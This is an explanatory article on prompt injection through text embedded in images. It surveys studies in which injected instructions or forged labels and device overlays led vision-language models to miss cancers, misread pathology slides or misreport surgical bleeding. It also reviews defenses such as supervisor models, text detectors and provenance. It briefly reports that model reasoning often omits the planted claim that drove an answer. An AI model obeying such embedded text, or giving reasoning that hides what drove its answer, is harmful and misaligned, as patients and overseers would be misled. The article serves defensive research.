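# Separating instructions from content in images that normally contain text

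## How models read text in images, and why instructions get mixed with content

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. People give these models scanned forms, slides, screenshots and medical images, most of which contain words. Embedded text means any words that are part of an image's pixels, harmless or not. It is often what the user is asking about, such as the total on an invoice or the label on a button that a software agent has to click.

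Outsiders can also put text in images. Prompt injection is content from an outsider that makes a model do something its user or operator (whoever built the application around the model) did not ask for. Images can carry it, as can web pages and emails. Painting over all the words in an image would largely solve the problem, but it would also erase the content of documents such as scanned forms.

### From pixels to tokens

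A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In most systems that also take images, a vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, divides the picture into small square patches and computes vectors from them. A second, smaller network converts these into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese open-weight model family in which the smaller network combines each two-by-two block of the encoder's vectors into a single visual token.

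Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, one visual token each, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. A companion guide, *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, gives the example of an A4 sheet scanned at 130 dots per inch, which measures 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. That makes 39 columns and 55 rows of patches, or 2,145 visual tokens. Older Claude models accept at most 1,568 tokens per image, so the page must be shrunk first, including its small print. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra.

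What happens next matters most for security. The visual tokens and the user's typed words go into one row. *Reading Images Like Texts*, a 2025 paper on how these models process pictures, writes the language model's input as

H⁰ = (v₁, …, vₘ, t₁, …, tₙ)

where the v's are the visual tokens and the t's are the typed ones. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, describe the same arrangement in Qwen 2.5 VL: the language model handles patch vectors just as it handles the vectors for words. Other designs go further. In the "early-fusion" models that *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers, patches and text pass through one shared network.

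The encoder produces 2,145 vectors, and the form's wording is somewhere among them, along with the ruled lines and the coffee stain. The system never produces a transcript in this process. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts words in an image into ordinary text, would give the application a string that it could search, log or put between quotation marks.

### Who may give orders

Authority is the right of a source (operator, user, document) to have its instructions followed. Chat systems mark authority with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of input as the operator's system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output. These tags are also part of the input. Training teaches a model to give them weight, but no mechanism stops it from following an instruction that appears inside the wrong tags.

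*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role tags affect a model's reading of text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal states. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a conversation placed entirely inside user tags. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text, so style had more influence than the tags. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

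Those experiments used only text, so they don't show that a typeface or a letterhead has the same effect. Another difficulty is that the example requests in Anthropic's guide put the image inside the user's message, beside the typed question. Even a tag that worked perfectly would therefore label a form written by a stranger as the user's words.

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". SQL injection, an older attack on databases, has a good fix: the programmer sends the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data. The agency's technical director thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, as Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated,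 NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) reported.

A short formula from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, pins down the situation:

y = M(S, Q, D ⊕ A)

Here M is the model, y is its response, S is the system policy, Q is the user's question, D is the source (for example, the form) and A is the attacker's text. The sign ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted A somewhere in D. The attacker can change only the source, not the policy, the question or the model, and usually cannot observe the model as it runs.

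Specialists call this indirect prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a systematic survey of prompt injection, defines the direct form as one in which the attacker's text arrives in the user's message. Two recent definitions of the indirect form depend on the source of the instruction and don't mention its wording. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) specifies an outside source with no legitimate right to direct the system, while *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) specifies a source that the system's own rules class as untrusted.

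### Five kinds of text on one form

Suppose an insurance clerk receives a paper claim for water damage. The clerk writes a note in the margin in pencil, scans the page, and asks a vision-language model to summarize the claim, list any missing documents, and follow the penciled note. The claimant is dishonest and knows that software will read the form.

| Kind of embedded text | On this form | What the model should do |
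|---|---|---|
| Facts the task needs | Policy number, date of the leak, sum claimed | Use them |
| Instructions to the person filling in the form | A printed line asking for receipts above a certain value | Treat it as content, and check whether the receipts are there |
| Instructions the user wants the model to follow | The clerk's note asking for all sums in euros | Follow it |
| Injected instructions | A line from the claimant telling the software to recommend payment | Leave it unexecuted, and perhaps mention it |
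| Injected claims | A forged stamp stating that an assessor has inspected the damage | Rely on it only after a check elsewhere |

An injected instruction is text that an attacker embeds in an image to tell the model to do something. An injected claim is also embedded by an attacker, but it is a false statement rather than an order.

A model can't reliably separate instructions from content by distrusting every imperative. The printed line about receipts and the clerk's note are both imperatives, but without the first the model can't say which documents are missing, and without the second it ignores its own user. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* that such sentences are common in ordinary material, since emails contain requests, manuals contain commands, and legal texts quote obligations. Injected instructions also don't have to be imperatives.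 Many of the test injections in that study are plain questions, and a model that answers one has left its task as much as a model that obeys a command. The claimant could also phrase the demand as a description of what the insurer's software normally does with claims like this one.

The same words can change category depending on who wrote them and whether that person may direct the model, and the image doesn't show either. If the claimant had penciled in the request for euros, it would be an injected instruction, though a harmless one. The clerk can help by saying in the typed prompt which marks are the clerk's own, but a claimant who guesses that clerks write in pencil can write in pencil too.

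Injected claims are worse because even perfect separation of instructions from data does not stop them. Suppose a model never obeys any text in D. The clerk asks whether anyone has inspected the damage, and the model reads the stamp as data and answers yes. The attack succeeds even though the model followed no injected instruction. Catching the false claim requires checking the assessor's own records. False device readouts laid over surgical video work the same way, since they display a value without giving an instruction.

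The formula covers this case if A can be a statement as well as a command. But in the experiments behind it, Liu and colleagues inserted only instructions and left each document's original facts in place, so a low success rate in such a test is not evidence about forged stamps. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, tests more than plain commands for a similar reason, and reports which forms of influence each defense does not address.

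### Scoring a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean utility is how well a model with a defense switched on does its task on inputs that carry no attack. Liu and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful if the visible response carries out the injected operation. They measure utility by how much the model's answers overlap with reference answers on untouched documents.

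Attack success rate and clean utility each mean little alone. A defense that blanks out every word on the insurance form reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the model can no longer summarize the form for the clerk. Turning the defense off gives the highest clean utility that model can reach and leaves it exposed to attacks.

A less obvious way for a model to cheat is to act as if an injected sentence were not there, instead of treating it as content. Attack success rate cannot distinguish the two behaviors, which is why clean utility needs careful measurement. Hermon and colleagues built 1,168 text examples in which the two lead to different answers. In one, the task is to list the universities that a document mentions, and the planted text is a question about which state Stanford is in. A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as data includes Stanford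 in the list, because the document now mentions it, while a model that ignores the question leaves Stanford out.

Here, security means the share of cases without a hijack, and fidelity means the share without suppression. None of the 48 tested combinations of model, settings and defense did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B with no defense reached 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. Adding SecAlign, a defense that retrains the model to resist injections, raised security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 71.0%. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a hijack does compared with a lost sentence, and that will differ between an insurer and a translation agency.

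Fidelity in this sense differs slightly from clean utility, because all the examples contain planted text. But the result suggests a problem with some tests of defenses on forms. If the clean test pages contain no printed instructions, a defense that drops every instruction-like line will get a perfect score. The clean pages therefore need to include printed instructions, such as the line about the receipts.

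The third term is adaptive attack, an attack revised in response to the defense it faces. *SoK* defines the attacker's aim as finding, among all possible texts x, the one with the highest probability of success.

sup over x of Pr[the response to x meets the attacker's goal]

A test with a fixed set of attacks estimates that probability only for the texts in the set. A persistent attacker could succeed at least as often as the test attacks did, and possibly far more often. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks routinely achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect reported scores on injection benchmarks. Hermon and colleagues used fixed test injections, so their security figures are optimistic.

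### Early history

The first well-known attack with embedded text involved no instructions. It targeted CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that matches pictures with captions and that people used as an image classifier. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), found that some of CLIP's internal units respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Handwritten words in a photograph could therefore change the classification, which OpenAI called a typographic attack. In an example that appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP classified an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod. Because CLIP could not follow instructions, the note would today be called an injected claim.

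Instructions embedded in content became a problem when chatbots began reading outside material. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and showed that text on a web page, invisible to the person browsing, could steer the Bing assistant reading it. They already expected images to carry such prompts. At first, prompts written in images were harmless because models read text in images poorly. When Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, wrote a prompt on a picture, the small open models LLaVA and PandaGPT did not respond to it, so the team used computed changes to the pixels instead. These invisible perturbations are a different problem because they contain no words to read, mark or remove.

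A year later, simply drawing a command onto the image sometimes worked. In *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) added text to each of 500 images telling the model to drop the user's task and do another. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did the attacker's task alone and got it right. GPT-4V switched tasks in 17.0% of cases and was right in 92.9% of those, for an attack success rate of 15.8%. The rate was 6.6% for Gemini and 0.6% for LLaVA-1.5. Attack success correlated with OCR skill (0.861), but this is thin evidence because it comes from only five models. A model must be able to read a command to follow it, but Liu and colleagues found that newer models often transcribe a command correctly without following it.

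Much stronger models have replaced the five that Kimura's team tested, so the 15.8% rate does not indicate the risk today. The team also tried warning GPT-4V, in one sentence, to disregard instructions in the image, which cut the rate to 1.8%. They did not report revising the attack to get around the warning.

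## Cancer scans with added text

Medical scans usually contain text. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require every mammogram to show permanently and legibly the patient's name and a second identifier, the date, the facility, the technologist, the view, and whether it is the left or right breast. The side marker goes near the armpit, and none of the text may cover anatomy. A left breast flipped horizontally looks much like a right one, so without the marker a reader may be unable to tell which side the image shows.

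Ultrasound images need labels because a still frame doesn't show how the operator held the probe or how the patient was lying. The American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine (AIUM) has standard terms for both. AIUM's *Standard Presentation and Labeling of Ultrasound Images* (2020) aims to reduce confusion and help whoever interprets the images later make a more accurate diagnosis. In a separate documentation guideline (2020), AIUM asks for the date and time, the body part and side, the orientation, and two safety indices for the machine's output. Sonographers also print measurements on the frame, such as the width of a lesion. Deleting all text from a scan would therefore remove information that the next reader needs.

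### The 2025 experiment

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested the effect of adding an instruction to cancer images. They used images from 18 patients with conspicuous cancers confirmed by tissue samples, three for each type of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy of the digestive tract, and stained tissue under a microscope. Between June and September 2024, they gave the images to Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core, and asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. They excluded Gemini 1.5 because its guardrails blocked radiology images. The injected instruction told the model to call the organ healthy. The paper reports 594 attacks in all.

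The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the scan itself, or in another image just before the scan. The headline results pool all three placements, so they don't measure the effect of embedded text alone. Typed and embedded instructions both did harm in nearly every comparison, though less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in a preceding image did less harm overall.

A physician read each answer and recorded whether the model had reported the cancer. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that did not. The team then calculated attack success by subtraction:

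attack success = miss rate with injection − miss rate without injection

| Model | Miss rate without injection | Miss rate with injection | Attack success as published | Share of otherwise detected lesions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

(For Claude 3 Opus the subtraction gives 35%, but the paper prints 33%.)

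This differs from the attack success rate in the previous section, which involves no subtraction. By that definition GPT-4o's rate would be 89%, but that would include cancers it misses without an attack. Subtraction removes those, but it makes weak models look more robust. Reka Core missed 41% of the lesions with no attack, so a perfect attack could add only 59 percentage points. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the increase in misses by the share of lesions that the model found without an attack. For Reka Core that is (92 − 41) / (100 − 41), or 86%. On this measure GPT-4o and Reka Core are equally easy to mislead, and Claude 3 Opus is slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of slightly better. The correction assumes that an injection never helps a model find a lesion.

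If a model reported no abnormality but added that it had ignored one as instructed, the physician scored the answer as harmless. That makes sense if a doctor reads the whole answer, but software that copies only the diagnosis field into a patient's record would pass on the wrong result.

The team also varied how visible the injected text was to a person, using plain, low-contrast and very small versions. This made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models, probably because they often failed to read the faint text. The miss rate fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These small samples are noisy, though, and the 14% is well below the 35% that Claude 3 Opus missed with no injection at all. Having a radiologist check the image before uploading it therefore offers little protection if the model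 reads faint text well. A model's poor reading isn't much of a defense either, since developers are trying to improve it.

### An ethical reminder and a supervisor

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defenses, separately and together. The first added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to keep to the highest ethical standards as a responsible medical AI system. The second added a supervisor, another instance of the same model, which received the first instance's answer and was instructed to search the image for malicious content. The supervisor could repeat the answer or write its own.

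Neither defense helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, alone or in combination. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the ethical reminder, the share of its answers on attacked images that reported no abnormality fell from 64.8% (35 of 54) to 27.8% (15 of 54). These figures include ordinary misses. The model missed 17% of the lesions without any attack, so the reminder may have removed most of the attack's effect on it.

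The team suggests that Anthropic's alignment training explains the improvement. That is possible, but Claude 3 Opus, also from Anthropic, did not improve. The comparison also covers only attacked images, so it does not measure performance on unattacked ones. A reminder that makes a model more willing to report disease might also produce more false alarms, and the study could not have detected them because every patient had cancer. The team also did not adapt the attack to the reminder, so 27.8% is not an estimate for an adaptive attacker.

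### Why a supervisor can make the same mistake

The supervisor receives the same image as the first model, including the injected instruction if it is still there, along with a first answer that already describes the organ as healthy. A second instance of the same model will also tend to make the same errors.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured this kind of shared failure in a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or non-cancer. The system diagnoses each photograph in two ways. An image-matching network finds similar photographs in a reference collection and takes the majority diagnosis, while a vision-language model examines the photograph and the retrieved cases and gives its own. The obvious safety check is to flag every case where the two diagnoses differ. The researchers added text contradicting the true diagnosis to each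 of 344 test photographs.

With only two possible diagnoses, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the check can never catch a case in which both routes fail. The largest share of faulty cases that it can catch is

R = (a + b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the share of cases in which only the matching route is wrong, b the share in which only the vision-language model is wrong, and c the share in which both are.

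When the system cropped each photograph to the lesion before matching, both routes were wrong in 55% of all cases, or 71% of the faulty cases, which leaves R at 29%. When it matched the whole photograph instead, both were wrong in 35% of all cases and R rose to 57%. The models, photographs and attack were the same, but the results differed because the matching network works on a small copy of its input. Cropping kept the injected text legible in that copy, while shrinking the whole photograph made the text too small for the network to read, so its second opinion was more useful.

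The two routes are not fully separate, because the vision-language model also sees the retrieved cases. Paul and colleagues write that "agreement is not independent verification." When they withheld those cases from the model, joint failures after cropping fell from 55% to 38%, so much of the problem remains even when the first route doesn't feed the second.

A text detector did much better than the other checks. When set to flag 5% of clean photographs, it flagged 83% of the attacked ones and 87% of the cases in which both routes failed after cropping. But this works because photographs of skin lesions normally contain no writing. The same detector would flag every mammogram, since the law requires text on all of them. Evidence from outside the image, such as a record of where the file came from or an earlier human review, would avoid this problem, but the team did not test it.

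### Labels that are supposed to be there

The 2025 experiment also doesn't show whether a defended model can still use a legitimate annotation, because none of its tasks depended on one. A companion study by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, *A pen mark is all you need*, comes closer to addressing this question. Pathologists often write on glass slides. A survey of five German institutes found pen marks on 18% of slides, and about two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. In a large public research collection, the team found notes such as the number of lymph nodes with cancer, the size of the tumor and the case number.

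In October and November 2024, the researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o the same slides with a correct handwritten label, a false one, or none. The models had to give the tumor's stage, count the affected lymph nodes, or identify a mutation. Without labels, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 64% depending on the task. With correct labels, the two Claude models reached 100% and GPT-4o reached 84%, while all three scored zero with false labels.

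Indirect hints also misled the models. The researchers invented a prostate cancer center and an ovarian cancer center, put their logos on slides, and asked which organ the tissue came from. When the slide had the wrong center's logo, no model got more than 9% right.

A label that a colleague wrote by mistake is not a prompt injection, but the same words from an attacker would be an injected claim. How the model should treat a label also depends on its task, which the image doesn't show. When the labels are correct, a score of 100% is good if the model's job is to transfer a pathologist's finding into a database. If the hospital wants an independent second reading, the model's reading is worthless because it copied the answer from the label.

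The researchers then told the models to focus only on the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks, but this hardly changed anything. With false labels and logos, accuracy stayed at or below 6.5%. With correct ones, it was at least 93%, and GPT-4o's rose from 91% to 100%. The researchers had also asked the models to flag suspicious or conflicting inputs, but the models flagged falsely labeled slides significantly more often than unlabeled ones only in the mutation task.

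Clusmann and colleagues suggest why the ethical reminder had worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while this instruction failed. An order to call a visible cancer healthy contradicts the picture and is plainly unethical, so a reminder about ethics can help the model reject it. A handwritten tumor stage looks like any other label, and no stage is more ethical than another. If they are right, the ethical reminder offers little protection against false claims.

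### Newer and specialist models

Eighteen cases is a small sample. The preprint, *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models in Oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2024), used only the nine liver cases, and attack success for Reka Core was 36%, compared with 51% in the final version. The sample sizes beside the final per-model rates add up to 509, not 594. Each case was a single image, whereas a radiologist would normally look through a series of CT slices. Two of the researchers, Jan Clusmann and Jakob Nikolas Kather, later helped extend the work to surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026).

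Newer general models are still vulnerable. Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, used the same design of 18 cancer cases in six kinds of image. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% against GPT-5 and 69% against Claude 4.1 Opus. The rate was lowest, at 38%, for MedGemma, a specialist medical model. The researchers suggest that medical training makes a model more resistant, but one specialist model is weak evidence for that. In the skin-lesion experiment, Paul and colleagues found the opposite with another medical model, LLaVA-Med. After cropping, it consistently gave the same wrong answer in 48% of attacked cases, compared with 40% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL. Part of that gap may be because LLaVA-Med used the system's tools less reliably.

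The most extreme results are from April 2026. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 harmless moles. The injection was a single word stating the wrong diagnosis, which is a claim rather than an instruction. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to at most 1.9%. A false word in the file's metadata, with no change to the pixels, lowered accuracy just as much. The models' stated confidence did not fall to match their accuracy. Repeating the query did not help, since three separate queries gave the same answer in at least 98% of cases.

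Güler and colleagues call this an upper bound because their attacker always knew the true diagnosis. The models were also not far above chance on the clean images, so they were extracting little visual evidence that could counter the label. The 2025 experiment was a fairer test in that respect because its cancers were conspicuous.

However, none of those patients was healthy, and false alarms can also do harm. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies, some with tumors and some without. With the text of a radiology report added to the images, all ten models reported a tumor in every healthy brain. Text that human reviewers could not see had a median attack success rate of 57%, compared with 97% for the visible report. A defensive prompt lowered the median rate for the hidden text to 44%,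 but three of the ten models still reported a tumor in every healthy brain.

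## Surgical video with false device readouts

In keyhole surgery the surgeon works from a video feed, and the equipment can display readings on it, such as the flow of gas into the abdomen. Detection software could add a status line showing whether it has found bleeding, and a forged line of this kind is an injected claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested such claims in February 2026 on 100 clips, most of them 30 seconds long, from public collections of operations and colonoscopies. There were eight tasks:

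- finding a gauze sponge, a needle or a specimen bag (three tasks)
- detecting bleeding
- detecting a polyp
- naming the phase of the operation
- grading how well the surgeon handles tissue
- scoring the "critical view of safety", which a surgeon should obtain during a gallbladder removal

The false overlays imitated the display of an automatic detection system. For example, one indicated no sponge while a sponge was in view. The models date from February 2024 to June 2025, so newer ones had already replaced some of them. Each figure below is the share of correct answers over three runs.

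| Model | No overlay | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip | False claim typed in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

(Qwen refused 7% of the inputs, and its figures leave those out.)

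Random guessing would score about 0.40 on this mix of tasks. With an overlay on the whole clip, three of the four models scored far lower, so they were mostly following the overlay rather than just getting confused.

Longer overlays did more damage, but an overlay lasting half the clip was nearly as harmful as one lasting the whole clip. Qwen's score fell by 31 percentage points even when the overlay appeared in only one of roughly 750 frames. One possible reason is that video models often process only a sample of the frames. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sample can include a briefly shown claim and miss much of the evidence against it.

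The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* describes current surgical uses of vision-language models as mostly experimental and advises against using their outputs as safety alerts without verification.

### Missed bleeding and false alarms

In the main test, every clip for the yes/no tasks contained the thing the model was asked about, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% without an overlay. A follow-up study of bleeding corrected this by using ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without. It also tried two less conspicuous overlays on the bleeding clips, one styled as an equipment readout and one in much smaller red text.

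| Model | Bleeding: no overlay | Bleeding: conspicuous overlay | Bleeding: equipment style | Bleeding: small red text | No bleeding: no overlay | No bleeding: conspicuous overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

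The overlays caused false alarms as well as missed bleeding. Qwen's 0.03 means it reported bleeding in almost every clip that had none. Even without an overlay, it raised a false alarm in 30% of those clips. A missed bleed is the more obvious danger because it can delay treatment, but the surgical team will also learn to ignore a system that keeps raising false alarms.

The equipment-style readout harmed o4-mini-high as much as the conspicuous overlay did, but it affected both Gemini models much less. Each figure comes from only ten clips, and the three answers about each clip are not independent, so small differences between models mean little.

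Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a person watch the display is not a sufficient safeguard, because forged text can look like part of the normal interface. The forged text might also never appear on the surgeon's own monitor, because the attacker in their scenario sits between the endoscopy equipment and the model.

### Does the text change what the model perceives?

The team also had the models reason in steps about the bleeding clips, assessing the blood's color, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. On clips with the conspicuous false overlay, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.67 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.57 to 0.70. It did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, and it lowered o4-mini-high's from 0.50 to 0.37, or about four fewer correct answers out of 30. The prompts for this test also included worked examples, which may explain part of the change.

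The overlay also made the intermediate answers less accurate. For o4-mini-high, accuracy on quantity fell from 73% to 33%. Across the models, accuracy fell less on color than on flow or quantity. Zhang and colleagues infer that the text corrupts the model's perception early on, as well as overriding its final decision.

Another explanation fits these results just as well. The model writes every step after it has processed the overlay. If it already treats bleeding as absent, it can stay consistent by describing the fluid as still and the amount as small. It doesn't have to change the color, because blood can be red without flowing. The written steps would then be wrong even if the model had detected the bleeding correctly.

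Studies of other models' internal states make this explanation more plausible. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with false typed captions and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four small models, including a smaller Qwen2.5-VL. The classifiers could recover what the picture showed and whether the caption matched it. Amplifying one internal component of Qwen2.5-VL improved its answers on nearly all the datasets, which could not have happened if the caption had erased the visual information. However, the pictures were stills of ordinary objects, which are easier to recognize than the flow of blood in a video.

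A model's written reasoning also doesn't reliably show what information it used. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) planted one false sentence about an image, such as one giving the wrong color for a cap, at the start of a model's reasoning. They tested ten open models on questions that each could answer unaided. On photographs, the models answered correctly 50% of the time after the false sentence and 94% of the time after a neutral one. Models that adopted the false claim usually still directed attention to the object it described. In more than half of the cases where models recovered, their reasoning never mentioned the false sentence.

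So the step-by-step answers can't establish that the overlay changed perception. A better test would examine internal states while a model processes the surgical clips. Outside researchers could do this with Qwen because its weights are public.

### What ignoring overlays would cost

A genuine gas-pressure readout and a forged one can look identical, so a defense needs testing on true overlays as well as false ones.

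Every overlay that Zhang and colleagues tested was false, so their study can't show what a model would lose by ignoring true ones. On the yes/no tasks, a model could have scored 100% by always contradicting the overlay. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) include true overlays in their video benchmark in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, partly to catch models that negate the text.

Zhu and colleagues measured all three conditions on everyday video. They built 5,063 test cases, each with a question about something visible and three versions of the video: one with no added claim, one with a true claim, and one with a false claim that differed from the true one in a single fact. Eleven models averaged 90.1% accuracy with no claim, 98.5% with a true claim and 51.9% with a false one. Of the answers that were right with no claim, 42.8% switched to match the false claim, and only 0.6% changed to a different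 wrong answer. The switch rate was 23.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and at least 44% for the other nine models.

These averages give a rough idea of when removing overlays is worthwhile. If p is the share of overlays that are false, leaving them all in gives an accuracy of

98.5(1 − p) + 51.9p

while removing them all gives 90.1. The two are equal when

p = (98.5 − 90.1) / (98.5 − 51.9) ≈ 0.18

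Removing every overlay therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 18% of them are false. Presumably far fewer are false in a real operating theater. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and an attacker can choose the moment when a wrong answer does the most harm.

The threshold also depends on how well the model does without the text. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays accompanied by true or misleading typed notes. GPT-5.5 identified the right finding in 30.4% of cases from the image alone, 70.8% with a true preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. By the same formula, ignoring the notes would improve accuracy only if more than about 67% of them were misleading. This example favors using the text because the true notes came from a radiologist's report on the same X-ray and so contained the answer. Gas pressure favors using the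 text even more, because a model that ignores the readout has no good way to estimate the pressure from the rest of the video.

### Checking the frames and the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues propose three defenses but do not test them: checking incoming frames for embedded text or unusual overlays, monitoring the model's reasoning for contradictions, and securing the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model.

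A check that flags any text would also flag every genuine readout. A check for unusual overlays might catch a conspicuous box but would be less likely to catch a forgery in the equipment's own style. Masking the text before the model receives the image would also hide the genuine values.

The reasoning monitor would raise an alert if, for example, the model described actively flowing red fluid and then concluded that there was no bleeding. But in the bleeding study, the intermediate answers tended to get worse along with the verdict, and a wrong description that agrees with a wrong verdict wouldn't trigger an alert. The paper gives only averages, so it doesn't show how many individual answers contradicted themselves.

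The experiment by Lyu and colleagues suggests that such a monitor could also flag correct answers. Among 24,451 responses to a planted false sentence, 742 settled on the false answer in the reasoning but then gave the right one, while only 22 settled on the right answer and then gave the false one. If a monitor had flagged these mismatches, almost all the flagged answers would have been correct. The false sentence was planted in the reasoning rather than the image, so the proportions may be different for overlays.

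*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to check each visual statement against the image. This can catch a description that is wrong but consistent with the verdict. However, the checking model would also receive the forged readout, so it has the same weakness as the supervisor in the earlier cancer study.

Zhu and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of the idea, called DEAR. One call to a model checks for conflicting accounts of the fact in question, without seeing any earlier answer. If it finds a conflict, another call decides which evidence is less credible and masks or removes it from the video. A fresh call then answers from the edited video, with no mention of the conflict in its prompt. In tests of three models on 500 videos, accuracy rose from 47–64% to 82–85% when the claims were false and stayed at about 98% when they were true.

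Removing the evidence was essential. When the researchers left the video unedited, accuracy for one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, dropped from 85.2% to 52.4%. The written reasoning suggests why, since 86% of the responses that noted conflicting evidence but still switched to the false answer explained the conflict away.

DEAR is the most promising of these checks, but it has not yet been tested as a defense for surgery. The models still chose the answer supported by the false claim in 12–15% of cases. The extra calls take time, which matters during live bleeding. Zhu and colleagues also studied misleading captions, not attackers who adapt to the defense. DEAR has no fixed rule that video outranks text, so a convincing enough forged readout might lead it to remove the genuine footage instead.

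### Establishing where a readout came from

Provenance, a record of where data came from and whether anyone has changed it, could distinguish a genuine readout from an identical forgery. One way to provide it is to send device values separately from the video, so that they never become part of the picture.

The medical imaging standard DICOM already has a format for storing surgical video and its associated data separately. Its *Realtime Video* supplement covers live video, audio and associated medical data in the operating room. In an example from DICOM (2022), software draws guide marks for the surgeon during cataract surgery. The system can store these marks and values such as pressure for each frame, separately from the video. Matching timestamps keep the streams aligned, and the original images remain free of overlays.

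A vision-language model could then receive clean video and a separate list of device values. Any status line in the picture would be suspect, and the application could ignore it without losing the real pressure reading. This works only if the equipment sends clean video. DICOM (2024) expects the first systems to rely on converters that accept ordinary video signals, and a converter can't restore a clean picture if the signal already has text on it.

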